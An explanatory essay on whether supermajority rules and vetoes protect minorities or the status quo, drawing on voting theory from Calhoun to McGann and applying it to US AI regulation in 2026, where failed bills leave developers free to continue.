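# Do vetoes protect minorities or the default? Supermajority rules and AI policy when inaction has consequences

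## Thresholds, vetoes and what happens when nothing passes

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to pass a proposal, such as 60% or two thirds of the votes. A veto lets one voter or body stop a proposal whatever the others want. Parliaments, constitutions, international organisations and company boards use one or the other, often because they hold that a bare majority should not be able to do as it likes with everyone else. Both let a minority block a proposal, in which case whatever was already happening continues.

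People disagree about whether blocking a proposal through a veto or supermajority rule benefits the minority the rule was meant to protect or whoever was already doing well under the status quo. The disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies keep building more capable systems while legislatures and treaty conferences argue over rules for them.

Supermajority rules began as a way to reach decisions without unanimity. Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of these rules, traces some of the earliest to papal elections. The electors had sought unanimity as a sign of divine guidance. When they lost hope of reaching it, they began to count votes, and a supermajority rule let them finish despite lasting disagreement. Only in the past two centuries have constitution-makers used these rules mainly to require more than a majority.

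### Votes to pass and votes to block

Suppose an assembly has 100 members, who all vote yes or no. The quota is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass. A blocking minority is a group just large enough to keep a proposal below its quota, so its size is the number of members, minus the quota, plus one. If the quota is 60, then 40 opponents cannot block a proposal, because the other 60 members can pass it, but 41 opponents can. Suppose also that ten of the members form a group with interests of its own.

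| Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Allies the group of ten needs to block | Allies the group of ten needs to pass its own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 40 | 41 |
| 60% | 60 | 41 | 31 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | 24 | 57 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Under simple majority, passing a proposal takes one more vote than blocking it, because a 50 to 50 tie changes nothing. At two thirds, 34 members can block a proposal that the other 66 support. A higher quota helps the group of ten block proposals, though perhaps less than one would expect, because the group cannot block anything alone until the quota reaches 91. Moving from simple majority to 60% means it needs nine fewer allies to stop a proposal but nine more to pass one.

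These figures hold only if everybody votes. As the legal scholar Vermeule (2005) points out in *Absolute Voting Rules*, a quota is incomplete until the rule also specifies what it is a share of. In one of his examples, 51 of 100 members must be present for a vote to count. If exactly 51 come and all of them vote, a majority of the votes cast is 26 and two thirds is 34, whereas a majority of the whole membership is 51 and two thirds is 67. In another example, 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. The proposal passes under an ordinary two-thirds rule, which counts only votes cast, but fails under a rule that requires a majority of all members. A majority rule can therefore be harder to satisfy than a two-thirds rule. When the quota is a share of all members, an absence hurts the proposal as much as a no vote does, and the absent member doesn't have to oppose it in public.

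### The default

Every voting rule has a default, which is what happens if no proposal passes. An assembly that rejects every bill on a subject has still decided that the old law, or no law, will apply to that subject.

Schwartzberg describes two votes that show how much depends on this. In 2005 British Columbia voted on a new electoral system, which an assembly of 160 citizens had worked out over months of study and debate. The provincial government required 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts but took only 57.7% of the vote, so the old system stayed with the support of 42.3% of voters. In California in 2008, a simple majority was enough to amend the state constitution. Proposition 8 passed with 52.3% and took away the right of same-sex couples to marry, which the state's supreme court had recognised six months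 before.

A 60% quota would have preserved same-sex couples' right to marry in California, and it did preserve an electoral system in British Columbia that most voters wanted to replace. Someone who approves of one result and regrets the other is judging the defaults, since the quota is the same in both cases. Schwartzberg calls the supermajority threshold a blunt instrument because it cannot ensure that the people it protects are the vulnerable ones.

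Przeworski (2009), a political scientist, comes to much the same view from the theory of voting in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*. A high quota gives up neutrality, the equal treatment of all options, and favours the status quo "in all realms", whatever it is. Przeworski adds that this bias is not logically necessary. A rule could let an extension of intellectual property rights take effect *unless* two thirds of the voters object. In the 100-seat assembly, 34 supporters would then be enough to change the law. He knew of no such rule in use.

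A country can also have a high quota without writing one down. If a legislature has two chambers of 50 seats and a bill needs a simple majority in each, 52 supporters are enough when they are evenly split, 26 in each chamber. But if all 50 members of the first chamber support the bill and only 25 of the second do, it fails with 75 supporters out of 100. That case is extreme, but Przeworski calculates that even a small difference in how two chambers are elected can raise the real requirement to two thirds. Presidents, monarchs and courts with the power to strike down laws raise it further. By his count, at the end of the twentieth century about 80% of representative institutions had a second chamber with some power over legislation, an outside authority able to block or delay it, or both.

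### Quotas, vetoes and consensus

In everyday speech, people use "veto" for any power to block, so the word covers three devices that distribute that power differently. *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists two of them as separate restraints on majorities: supermajority rules, and unelected authorities with a veto over government policy, such as militaries and monarchies.

A supermajority quota is anonymous, meaning that only the number of votes matters, not who casts them. In a 100-member chamber, any 41 members can stop a bill that needs 60 votes, and they can be a different 41 next week. A sponsor who is one vote short can seek the missing vote from any opponent.

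A veto belongs to a named holder, and no one else's consent can replace theirs. If five members of the 100-seat assembly have a veto and the quota stays at 51, each of the five can stop a bill that the other 99 support, while an ordinary member needs 49 allies to stop one. The sponsor has to satisfy all five, and any of them can demand concessions in return.

Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no member objects. In the table this looks like unanimity, since any member can veto the proposal. But a rule that requires 100 yes votes counts an absent or undecided member as an opponent, while a consensus rule counts the same member as accepting the proposal. To use the veto under consensus, a member has to object openly, perhaps alone and in front of more powerful members, so power may be less equal in practice than on paper.

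### Why the default matters for AI

Where no law forbids building or releasing an AI system, a failed bill leaves developers free to continue. This was broadly the position in the United States in 2026. An executive order in June set up a 30-day government review of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to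 a run of safety failures.

Congress, meanwhile, had passed nothing to replace this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Nobody had to vote the bills down for them to stall, and AI development continued in the meantime.

The freedom to continue is limited by state AI laws and by federal practice, which by December had become stricter than the June order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before an advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. That bill and two others would each give the government power to block dangerous models. Until one of them passes, much of the restraint depends on executive practice, which a president can change without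 a vote.

Political delay is usually bearable, because a legislature that fails to pass a parking rule this year can pass it next year. With AI, some of what happens in the meantime may be permanent. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Some workers who have left an automated trade will not return when a law to protect them finally passes. In a leaked prospectus that Basu cites, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

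Restraint can also do damage that is hard to repair. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A country that falls behind might not catch up by repealing the law that held it back. The possibility of permanent harm therefore does not by itself show which outcome a voting rule should favor, but it does mean that waiting until more people agree has consequences too.

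A veto could also work against AI developers if the default restricted them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in rules about what they may compute. Those rules can expire, and the chips then fall back on a stricter set. If new rules need the consent of every approver, any one of them could halt the whole industry. The paper says this might be desirable, since AI development would then proceed only with the consent of all the major stakeholders, but it expects that major states would probably refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. Development continues when a proposal is blocked in Congress, but the same veto power could stop it under this scheme.

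### Which minority?

"Protecting the minority" sounds like one aim, but in AI policy the word can refer to groups with little in common.

In the United States, people who are content with the pace of AI or want it faster are in the minority. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it too slow, and most of the rest thought the pace about right. These figures don't measure support for any particular bill, since plenty of people who say "too fast" would dislike the details of a given law. Still, if a blocking minority in Congress stops a measure to slow development, the result suits the roughly one third of adults who are content with the pace or want it faster.

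If a minority is defined by what its members stand to lose, it may be the workers in one trade. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night and fears for his job. Truck drivers are a small share of voters, but about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a priority. However, the drivers need a law to pass, and a higher quota makes that harder.

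People whose values differ from those of most of their fellow citizens can become a persistent minority, a group that loses vote after vote because the same majority keeps forming against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of indigenous peoples in developed societies. It distinguishes their problem from tyranny of the majority, because the majority may sincerely try to treat the group well, but by a standard the group does not share. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that those who equate democracy with majority rule cannot explain the inequality that members of such groups face. A community that objected on principle to AI in its schools or courts could be in this position and would have good reason to want a veto. A 60% quota would give it one only if it held 41 of 100 seats or found enough allies to reach that number.

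In international talks the members are states, and the minority may be a small country with no leading AI developer that worries about the weapons others will build or the rules they will write. A consensus rule lets that country block proposals from the United States or China, but also lets either of them block a treaty the small country badly wants.

Finally, the minority may be a handful of AI companies. They have no seats in a legislature, but a higher quota reduces the number of legislators they have to persuade to block a bill, from 50 in 100 to 41 or 34. This fits Przeworski's view that the minority with most to fear from majority rule is "the propertied". But the companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord and called it only "a start", and Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing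 frontier development.

Defenders of high thresholds argue that they let people who would otherwise be outvoted block measures that would seriously harm them. Critics argue that high thresholds protect whoever gains from inaction, which in AI policy usually means those who gain from continued development. Others would set the threshold for each measure based on whether passing a bad rule or failing to pass a good one would do more damage.

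## The case that high thresholds protect minorities

John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and US vice president before the American Civil War, built one of the first full theories of the minority veto in *A Disquisition on Government*, an essay in the collection *Union and Liberty*. He argued that people feel what happens to them more strongly than what happens to others, so anyone who holds power will be tempted to use it for their own benefit. Elections transfer control from the rulers to the majority that elects them, and Calhoun saw no reason why a majority would behave better than any other ruler.

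Calhoun's main example was taxes. Even if everyone pays the same rate, some people get back more than they paid through government salaries, contracts and public works, while others get back less. If the people who gain are a majority, they can keep voting for higher taxes and live at everyone else's expense, under a law that looks equal. He thought a written constitution would not stop them because the majority would also control how the government interpreted it. The minority would insist on a narrow reading but could not enforce it.

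His remedy was to require the separate consent of every major interest in the country, given through its own majority or its own representatives. This is a concurrent majority, whereas a numerical majority is just the larger number of people. In the 100-seat assembly with a group of ten, six of the ten could stop a bill that the other 94 members support. Under a two-thirds rule, the whole group would need 24 allies to stop a bill.

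Calhoun accepted that no government could identify every interest. He thought consulting a few large ones would be enough, because the gains from exploiting the few people left out would be too small to be worthwhile once shared among so many. This reasoning offers little assurance to a group too small to be consulted.

Critics of high thresholds worry that nothing would ever pass. Calhoun, who praised Poland for letting a single member stop its parliament, replied that necessity forces people to compromise. He argued that twelve jurors nearly always reach a unanimous verdict, often on evidence that divides experienced judges, because they know they must. A country has an even stronger motive, in his view, because anarchy follows if its government stops. But his argument works only when everyone finds failure intolerable. If one AI bill fails, the government carries on, so opponents who are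 content with the default have little reason to compromise.

The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* describes Calhoun's political thought as a consistent defence of the slaveholding states, which were a minority in the Union. According to Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell*, the Confederate constitution later embodied his theories. His *Disquisition* calls the belief that all men are born free and equal unfounded and false.

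The theory's use in defending slavery does not make it unsound, but it does expose a gap. The theory protects whichever groups already have recognised representatives. The slaveholding states had them and the people they enslaved did not, so a veto for the slaveholders would have protected one minority's power over another.

*The Worst Form Of Government (Except For Everything Else We've Tried)*, a forum post, recommends the same basic design to housemates, co-founders and company boards, and alludes to OpenAI's board. It says they should settle their current disputes, then give each main faction a veto over future ones, with ordinary voting inside each faction. The post argues that this avoids a damaging falling-out.

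### Buchanan and Tullock's cost model

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a more general case in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which future votes that person will win. The person faces two kinds of cost.

External costs are the costs that other people's decisions impose on you. A factory imposes one when its smoke dirties your laundry. Buchanan and Tullock also count a tax you voted against that pays for services to somebody else. These costs fall as the quota rises, because fewer decisions can pass against your wishes. Under unanimity they reach zero, since you would never consent to a decision that harmed you.

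Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the quota, very steeply near unanimity, when everyone has to be persuaded. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock drew these curves without numbers, but two simple formulas show how the model works. Let *q* be the quota as a share of the votes, external costs 100(1−*q*)² and decision costs 50*q*². If the quota rises slightly, external costs fall at a rate of 200(1−*q*) and decision costs rise at a rate of 100*q*. The total is smallest where the two rates are equal:

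200(1−*q*) = 100*q*, so 300*q* = 200 and *q* = 2/3.

Raising the quota reduces external costs but increases decision costs, and the total is lowest at two thirds.

These formulas leave out the cost of inaction. A higher quota blocks good proposals as well as bad ones, and if a problem is getting worse, each blocked remedy lets it do more harm. Suppose this cost is also 50*q*². The costs that rise with the quota then total 100*q*² and grow at a rate of 200*q*. Setting 200(1−*q*) equal to 200*q* gives a best quota of one half.

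| Quota | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Cost of inaction | Total including inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| 60% | 16.0 | 18.0 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 52.0 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| Unanimity | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The totals are nearly the same with a 60% quota as with a two-thirds quota, so on these figures the choice between them matters much less than whether inaction does any harm.

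In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock themselves treat a failure to take useful joint action as a cost, and they say that decision costs should include the value of agreements that people never reach. A defender of high quotas can accept this and reply that bad decisions do more harm than the example assumes. If external costs double to 200(1−*q*)², the best quota returns to two thirds, even with inaction included. The model therefore supports a high quota only for someone who already believes that bad decisions do more damage than missed good ones. Other writers turn this comparison into a formula for the quota.

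Buchanan and Tullock wanted different quotas for different kinds of decision. They expected a rational person to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away people's property or basic rights. The same person would accept a lower quota for schooling, fire safety or mosquito control, because leaving these matters to private choice also has drawbacks. They saw nothing special about a simple majority for either kind of decision. On their account, 51% is not much better than 49%, and majority rule is one of many practical compromises. People adopt it because unanimity takes too long.

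Vanberg (Liberty Matters, 2013) applies the same reasoning to businesses and sports clubs. Their members know the rules will need to change as the world does, so they have prudent reasons to give up an individual veto. Few people in the tradition that treats unanimity as the ideal recommend using it.

### Keeping bad law out of the constitution

In *A pragmatic defense of originalism*, the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend high thresholds for a narrower purpose, which is passing entrenched laws, such as the provisions of a constitution. An ordinary vote cannot repeal these laws, so a bad one does harm for a long time, and they think a bare majority is likely to pass a bad one.

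One danger of entrenching laws is partisanship. A party might entrench low taxes and low debt only because it fears its rivals will entrench expensive welfare programmes when they take power, even if both parties think the country would be better off with neither entrenched. Another is that people assume too readily that current trends will continue, so they write today's circumstances into permanent law. The losing side, stuck with a law it hates and cannot repeal, may also lose its loyalty to the constitution as a whole.

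A supermajority rule makes all this less likely because one party can seldom meet the quota alone. McGinnis and Rappaport give another reason in *An Originalist Future* (2014). When a law will be hard to repeal, people can't be sure how it will affect them or their children decades later. This uncertainty, which they call a veil of ignorance, encourages people to choose rules that would be fair to them in any position. A member of today's largest church might support religious freedom for all because their grandchildren could belong to a small one.

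Their main evidence is the US Constitution, which needed the consent of nine of the thirteen states. They credit that requirement with producing both federalism and the Bill of Rights. Rappaport also points out, in *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, that American constitutional rights are not absolute. Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states can remove any of them by amendment, so a right is a rule protected by a very high quota. California's Proposition 8 shows how much weaker that protection is under a simple majority.

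The same history also counts against them, since the founders' high quota left slavery in place. McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledge that excluding African Americans and women was a serious defect, but argue that later amendments corrected its worst consequences. In the *Liberty Forum on Originalism and the Good Constitution*, Rappaport replies to the legal scholar Richard Epstein that only "appropriate" supermajority rules tend to give good results, and that a rule that shuts out a class of voters isn't appropriate. This is a fair answer, but it concedes a lot, because a high quota blocks only measures that harm people who have a vote and leaves everyone else no better protected than the enslaved were under Calhoun's scheme.

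The argument also doesn't apply to most AI bills. The next legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and McGinnis and Rappaport are fairly comfortable with majority rule for such statutes, except on government spending, where they wanted a supermajority rule. *Getting from Here to There* (Baker and Dinkin 1999) reports that they were wary of extending that rule to regulation, because it would make it easier for companies to block a pollution law. It would also make it easier for AI developers to block a safety law.

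Baker and Dinkin disagree and would require a supermajority for all federal legislation. In their view, interest groups back regulation more often than they oppose it. Their example is a rule that limits who may make a product and how much, which can be worth as much to existing producers as a subsidy. An AI licensing law that kept small rivals out of the market would fit this description. A high quota would make both this law and the safety law harder to pass, and neither side offers a way to raise the barrier for only one of them.

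### When a later vote cannot undo the decision

The argument for protection is much stronger when the 100-seat assembly proposes to train an AI model on the state's archive of recordings from a small indigenous people and to publish the model's weights. Ten members represent that people, who regard many of the recorded ceremonies as secret. The other ninety see a useful cultural project, and have outvoted the ten on most things for decades.

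Critics of high quotas put great weight on a losing group's chance to win a later vote, since under majority rule it can try to lure members away from the winning coalition. That chance would help the ten very little, because even if they eventually found 41 allies and repealed the law, nobody could recall the copies. McGinnis and Rappaport favor requiring broad agreement on constitutional text because a mistake there will last, and that reason applies just as well to an ordinary bill whose effects are permanent in practice.

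Buchanan and Tullock's model also gives some support. It includes the expected costs of a decision over all future years, so permanent harm counts for more than harm a later vote could stop. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they also observe that people can limit what a local majority does to them by moving elsewhere, but moving doesn't help once an AI model's weights are available worldwide.

Still, Buchanan and Tullock's model does not quite fit a persistent minority, because it assumes that people choose the voting rule without knowing whether they will usually win or lose. Where society divides into predictable coalitions and one already has the upper hand, they say that their analysis has "little relevance", because the dominant group would never choose equal rules out of self-interest. The ninety know that they will not become members of the ten. To justify protection, a defender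 has to add a moral premise that does not come from the cost curves, for instance that people *ought* to choose rules as if they did not know which group they belonged to. Many readers will accept that premise.

Buchanan and Tullock advise divided societies, where they expect both external costs and decision costs to be high, to decide fewer things collectively. In the archive example, that would help only if the indigenous people owned the recordings. If a company already had copies, leaving the matter to private choice would let the company publish them.

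If the ninety vote together, only a quota of 91 or more would protect the ten, and a quota that high for all business would let *any* ten members stop a budget or a flood defence. Giving the people's own representatives a veto over the use of their recordings would protect them with far less disruption. This is closer to Calhoun's device than to a supermajority rule, but it has a much smaller scope and, unlike his, is held by the vulnerable group. The case of the persistent minority is therefore a good argument for narrow vetoes, but a much weaker one for a general 60% rule.

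### The holdout objection

The political philosopher Brian Barry warned in 1965 that people can use a veto for attack as well as defence. A group that has no real objection to a proposal can refuse its consent until it gets something in return, and worthwhile projects may fail because the group demands too much. Baker and Dinkin quote McGinnis and Rappaport, who similarly describe a holdout in a legislature as a member who would otherwise support a bill but refuses in order to extract additional benefits.

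Defenders of high quotas freely admit that a unanimity rule encourages voters to hold out. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that each voter under such a rule has a monopoly on their own consent, which everyone else needs. Each can try to claim the entire gain from an agreement, and whoever seems most stubborn and unreasonable is rewarded. Buchanan and Tullock thought this would make agreement in a large group almost impossible.

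*The Costs of Decision-Making* recommends a threshold short of unanimity, so that the sponsor of a proposal can do without any particular holdout. It cites towns where objections from 20% of nearby property owners can block a change to the planning rules. An owner who demands a fortune for their consent risks getting nothing, because the developer can turn to the neighbours. Even a stubborn owner is likely to accept reasonable compensation, for fear that too few others will join the protest. This protection against holdouts depends on how far support exceeds the threshold. In a 100-seat assembly with a quota of 80, the sponsor of a bill that 90 members like can ignore up to ten who try to sell their votes. If only 80 like it, each of them can name a price.

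Baker and Dinkin similarly argue that each increase in the quota screens out many bad bills and adds little holdout power when the quota is just above a simple majority, but screens out few and adds a lot near unanimity. They conclude that the question is which supermajority to adopt, though they do not name a figure. Their reasoning supports something like 60% over 95%.

However, it does nothing about a veto with a named holder, such as the indigenous representatives' veto in the archive case. Their veto protects them because the ninety cannot act without their consent, which also makes it valuable as a bargaining tool.

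A demand for payment can be legitimate rather than extortionate. Buchanan and Tullock regard compensation as the proper way to win consent. In their example of a smoky factory, residents pay taxes towards a device that cleans the smoke, the owners receive a subsidy for installing it, and everyone can agree. Truck drivers who refused to approve self-driving trucks until the government funded their retraining would be asking for something similar. If they demanded a new stadium instead, they would be holding out. But people bargaining over a settlement have good reason to exaggerate their losses, so an outsider may struggle to tell an honest demand from an inflated one.

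*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) proposes a test for this, in response to the fear that vetoes cause deadlock in ethnically divided societies, many of which give each community a veto to protect its vital interests. A community would have to justify its veto by public reason, roughly, with reasons that citizens with different beliefs and ways of life could accept. The indigenous representatives could argue that nobody should publish private ceremonies without the consent of the people who perform them, but they could not defend a refusal whose real purpose was to get a new bridge.

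The test would deter crude extortion, but it could also reject sincere people whose deepest reasons are religious and make little sense to outsiders. If the judges who apply it answer to the majority, the minority's protection again depends on how the majority reads the rules, which is why Calhoun did not trust a written constitution.

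## The case that high thresholds protect whoever gains from inaction

The power to block laws does not help people who need a law to pass. Critics of high thresholds build on this point, and the most exact statement of their concern is a theorem. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician May (1952) proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four modest conditions.

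### May's theorem

Suppose the 100-seat assembly has one bill before it, so that the two options are the bill and the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the conditions under these names:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if members swap votes with each other, the result stays the same.
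- Neutrality: if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and another member moves to it, that option wins.

Hansen (2009) goes through the short proof of May's theorem in a set of slides. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the members split 50 to 50 and the rule makes the bill the winner. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the default to win. But the count is still 50 to 50, so the bill must also win, which is a contradiction. An even split must therefore be a tie. If one member then moves to the bill, positive responsiveness makes it the winner, and it still wins if more members join. By neutrality, the same holds for the default, so the rule must be simple majority.

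A two-thirds quota preserves anonymity, since any 67 of the 100 members can pass the bill, but it violates neutrality. If 60 members support the bill and 40 oppose it, the default wins. If all 100 switch sides, the default wins again, this time with 60 votes. Under simple majority, an assembly that treats a tie as a defeat favors the default only at exactly 50 to 50. A two-thirds quota also favors the default at every count from 51 to 66 votes for the bill.

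A designer could restore neutrality by requiring two thirds for *either* option and calling anything in between a tie. That breaks positive responsiveness, because a 60 to 40 vote would be a tie and would remain one at 61 to 39. It also leaves open whether developers may release AI models while the assembly is tied over a bill to restrict them.

The theorem covers only two options. In a passage Hansen quotes, Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern voting theory, pointed out that several other methods meet May's conditions when there are more than two. This limit matters little here because a final vote on a bill has only two options.

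Rappaport accepts that supermajority rules break neutrality, but argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that this shows only that favouring one option needs a justification. For government spending, his justification is that special interests push disproportionately for spending laws, and a three-fifths quota offsets their influence. He compares the rule to the way people who know they overeat make it harder for themselves to get food. In his view, democracy should be judged by its results, and an abstract idea of equality is a poor reason to keep an inferior rule.

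This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem settles the matter. Even Schwartzberg accepts some bias. In *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), a chapter of her book, she credits Rousseau and Condorcet with seeing that a high threshold is valuable when a wrong decision is a grave risk, as when a jury might convict an innocent person. Przeworski lists three grounds for abandoning neutrality: a right may deserve priority, experts may know the correct answer, or one mistake may be worse than the other. But he adds that each is an exception. A single quota for all bills applies the bias even where nobody has justified it.

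The comparison with overeating is also limited because dieters know they tend to eat too much, whereas legislators disagree about whether they regulate AI too much or too little. Dieters also bear the consequences of their own rule, but the people who suffer when a safety bill fails are often not the people who blocked it.

### When doing nothing is also a decision

The political scientist Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that when people disagree and something must happen either way, someone has to live with an outcome they did not agree to. On his account, a failed proposal cannot leave everyone alone, though defenders of high thresholds often assume it does. He quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that government inaction is "as much a choice of policy as government action".

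Suppose a state uses an AI system to decide claims for disability benefits, and a bill would give every claimant the right to a human review. If 60 of the assembly's 100 members support the bill but passage requires 67, it fails and claimants keep receiving automated decisions. The 40 opponents avoid a law they didn't want, which leaves the 60 supporters under an arrangement they voted to end. Nobody asked the claimants to consent to that arrangement, and no rule could have satisfied both sides.

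Rae calculates in the footnotes that if each of *n* citizens has an independent chance *p* of being harmed by a policy, the chance that it harms nobody is (1−*p*)ⁿ. With a thousand citizens and a 1% risk for each, that is about one in 23,000. The same arithmetic applies to leaving things as they are, so in a large country both passing a bill and blocking it will almost always hurt somebody.

A defender can answer that governments are more responsible for harm they inflict than for harm they fail to prevent. Many people believe this, and it would justify some bias towards inaction. Rae replies that much private power, including ownership, depends on public rules. He complains that a strict right of consent would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than help to feed somebody else's sick child. He can keep the coat because the law protects his title to it. A company's freedom to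 deploy an AI system also depends on contracts and property rights that courts enforce, so the state partly creates the default.

Schwartzberg's example of harmful inaction is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. The US Congress approved it in 1972 by far more than the required two thirds. Thirty-five states ratified it, but the Constitution required 38. Seven more votes across the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida would have been enough. The high threshold kept seven tenths of the states from extending a right, and it didn't protect a vulnerable group.

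### McGann's eight voters

The political scientist Anthony McGann goes further than Rae, arguing that simple majority rule protects minorities better than any higher quota does. One of his examples has eight voters in three groups, and it is easier to follow if we give them a specific issue to vote on.

Suppose the eight sit on a committee that must decide how strict AI safety rules should be and how large a fund to create for paying workers who lose their jobs to AI. Three members want light rules and no fund. Three want strict rules and no fund. The last two, the workers' pair, want moderate rules and a large fund. On a chart with strictness on the horizontal axis and fund size on the vertical axis, the three groups' positions form a triangle, and each member prefers outcomes closer to their own corner.

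With a quota of 5, any two groups can pass a proposal. The pair can supply the missing votes to either large group, so it has as much bargaining power with two votes as a large group has with three. If the law now provides moderate rules and no fund, the pair can offer the light-rules group slightly lighter rules in return for a small fund, and both gain. The strict-rules group can then make the pair a better offer. Any outcome can be overturned, because there are always five members who prefer another.

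Under a quota of 6, the pair loses all influence. With either large group it has only five votes, while the two large groups together have exactly six. They can agree on how strict the rules should be and leave the fund at zero, since paying into it would take the outcome further from what both want. The pair cannot stop them, because blocking now takes three votes. If a fund already existed, the two large groups could abolish it.

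With a quota of 7, every successful proposal needs support from all three groups, so the pair gains a veto, but so does everyone else. Any move from one point inside the triangle to another takes the outcome further from at least one corner, and the group at that corner will block it. The law therefore stays as it was when the committee adopted its quota. A generous fund would be safe, but a committee that started with no fund would never create one. McGann calls this a "tyranny of the status quo".

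| Quota | Votes to block | Who can pass a proposal | Outcomes no proposal can beat | Position of the workers' pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Any two groups | None | Equal bargaining power |
| 6 | 3 | The two large groups | Any level of strictness between theirs, with no fund | No influence |
| 7 | 2 | Only a coalition drawn from all three groups | Every point in the triangle | Can keep a fund but not win one |

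McGann accepts that higher quotas help minorities that like the status quo, or that are large and united enough to block changes, but at the expense of smaller and more scattered groups. In AI policy, legislators who want no new rules can unite easily, while those who speak for truck drivers, illustrators and translators may each want a different law.

High quotas can also lead people to defend a status quo they dislike. McGann draws on a laboratory experiment in which Laing and Slotznick found this pattern. Voters may block an improvement because a later proposal could then lead to an outcome they like even less than the status quo. A legislator who doesn't object to requiring developers to report accidents might still vote against the requirement for fear that licensing would come next.

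### The worst outcome a voter may be stuck with

McGann's general result, his Proposition 1, concerns the worst outcome that a voter may be unable to overturn. Take any voter *i* and collect all the outcomes that no coalition including *i* could replace with something its members all prefer, given the quota *q*. Let *m*ᵢ(*q*) be the value to *i* of the worst outcome in this collection. The proposition is that

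*m*ᵢ(*q*) ≥ *m*ᵢ(*q*+1).

The proof rests on the fact that if five people cannot find an alternative they all prefer, requiring a sixth person to agree will not help. Raising the quota can therefore add outcomes to the collection but never remove any, so the worst outcome in it can only stay the same or get worse.

On the committee, raising the quota from 5 to 6 sharply reduces the power of a member of the workers' pair to overturn outcomes. With a quota of 5, that member can find partners to overturn every outcome except the pair's favorite. With a quota of 6, every winning coalition that includes the member must contain people from all three groups, and such a coalition cannot agree to leave any point in the triangle. The member could be stuck with no fund and either the lightest or the strictest rules.

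McGann asks which quota people would choose if they did not know their own interests or the status quo. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he assumes they would try to make their worst possible position as good as possible. They would then choose simple majority, since a quota below half could let two contradictory proposals both pass.

The proposition is correct, but it covers only a voter's chance of escaping a bad outcome and leaves out the chance of landing in one. Simple majority makes a bad law easier to repeal but also easier to pass, so someone who already knows that the default suits them has good reason to want a high quota. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of Schwartzberg's book in The New Republic, Vermeule sensibly concludes that supermajority rule has no single effect. A lower threshold is better for a minority that the status quo already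 oppresses, so the effect depends on who the minority is and what the status quo is at the time of the vote. McGann thinks people cannot know far ahead what the status quo will be, partly because technology changes what a law does.

He also points to the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, whose legislatures work largely by simple majority with few outside checks, and which are neither unstable nor notorious for abusing minorities. Przeworski, citing McGann's research, adds that countries with a single chamber, no outside veto and no constitutional review do not seem more prone to violate rights. This is useful evidence against the fear that majority rule leads to oppression, but weaker evidence that the voting rule explains these outcomes, because the countries McGann names also elect their parliaments proportionally and give opposition parties real influence in committees.

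### Who gains in practice

Przeworski thinks the propertied have the most to fear from majority rule, so he describes devices such as second chambers as "hidden trenches around property". He accepts some limits on majorities, since they can be "foolish, ephemeral, and vicious", but he would prefer explicit rules about which issues need more than a majority. Anyone who wants special protection for property would then have to argue for it openly.

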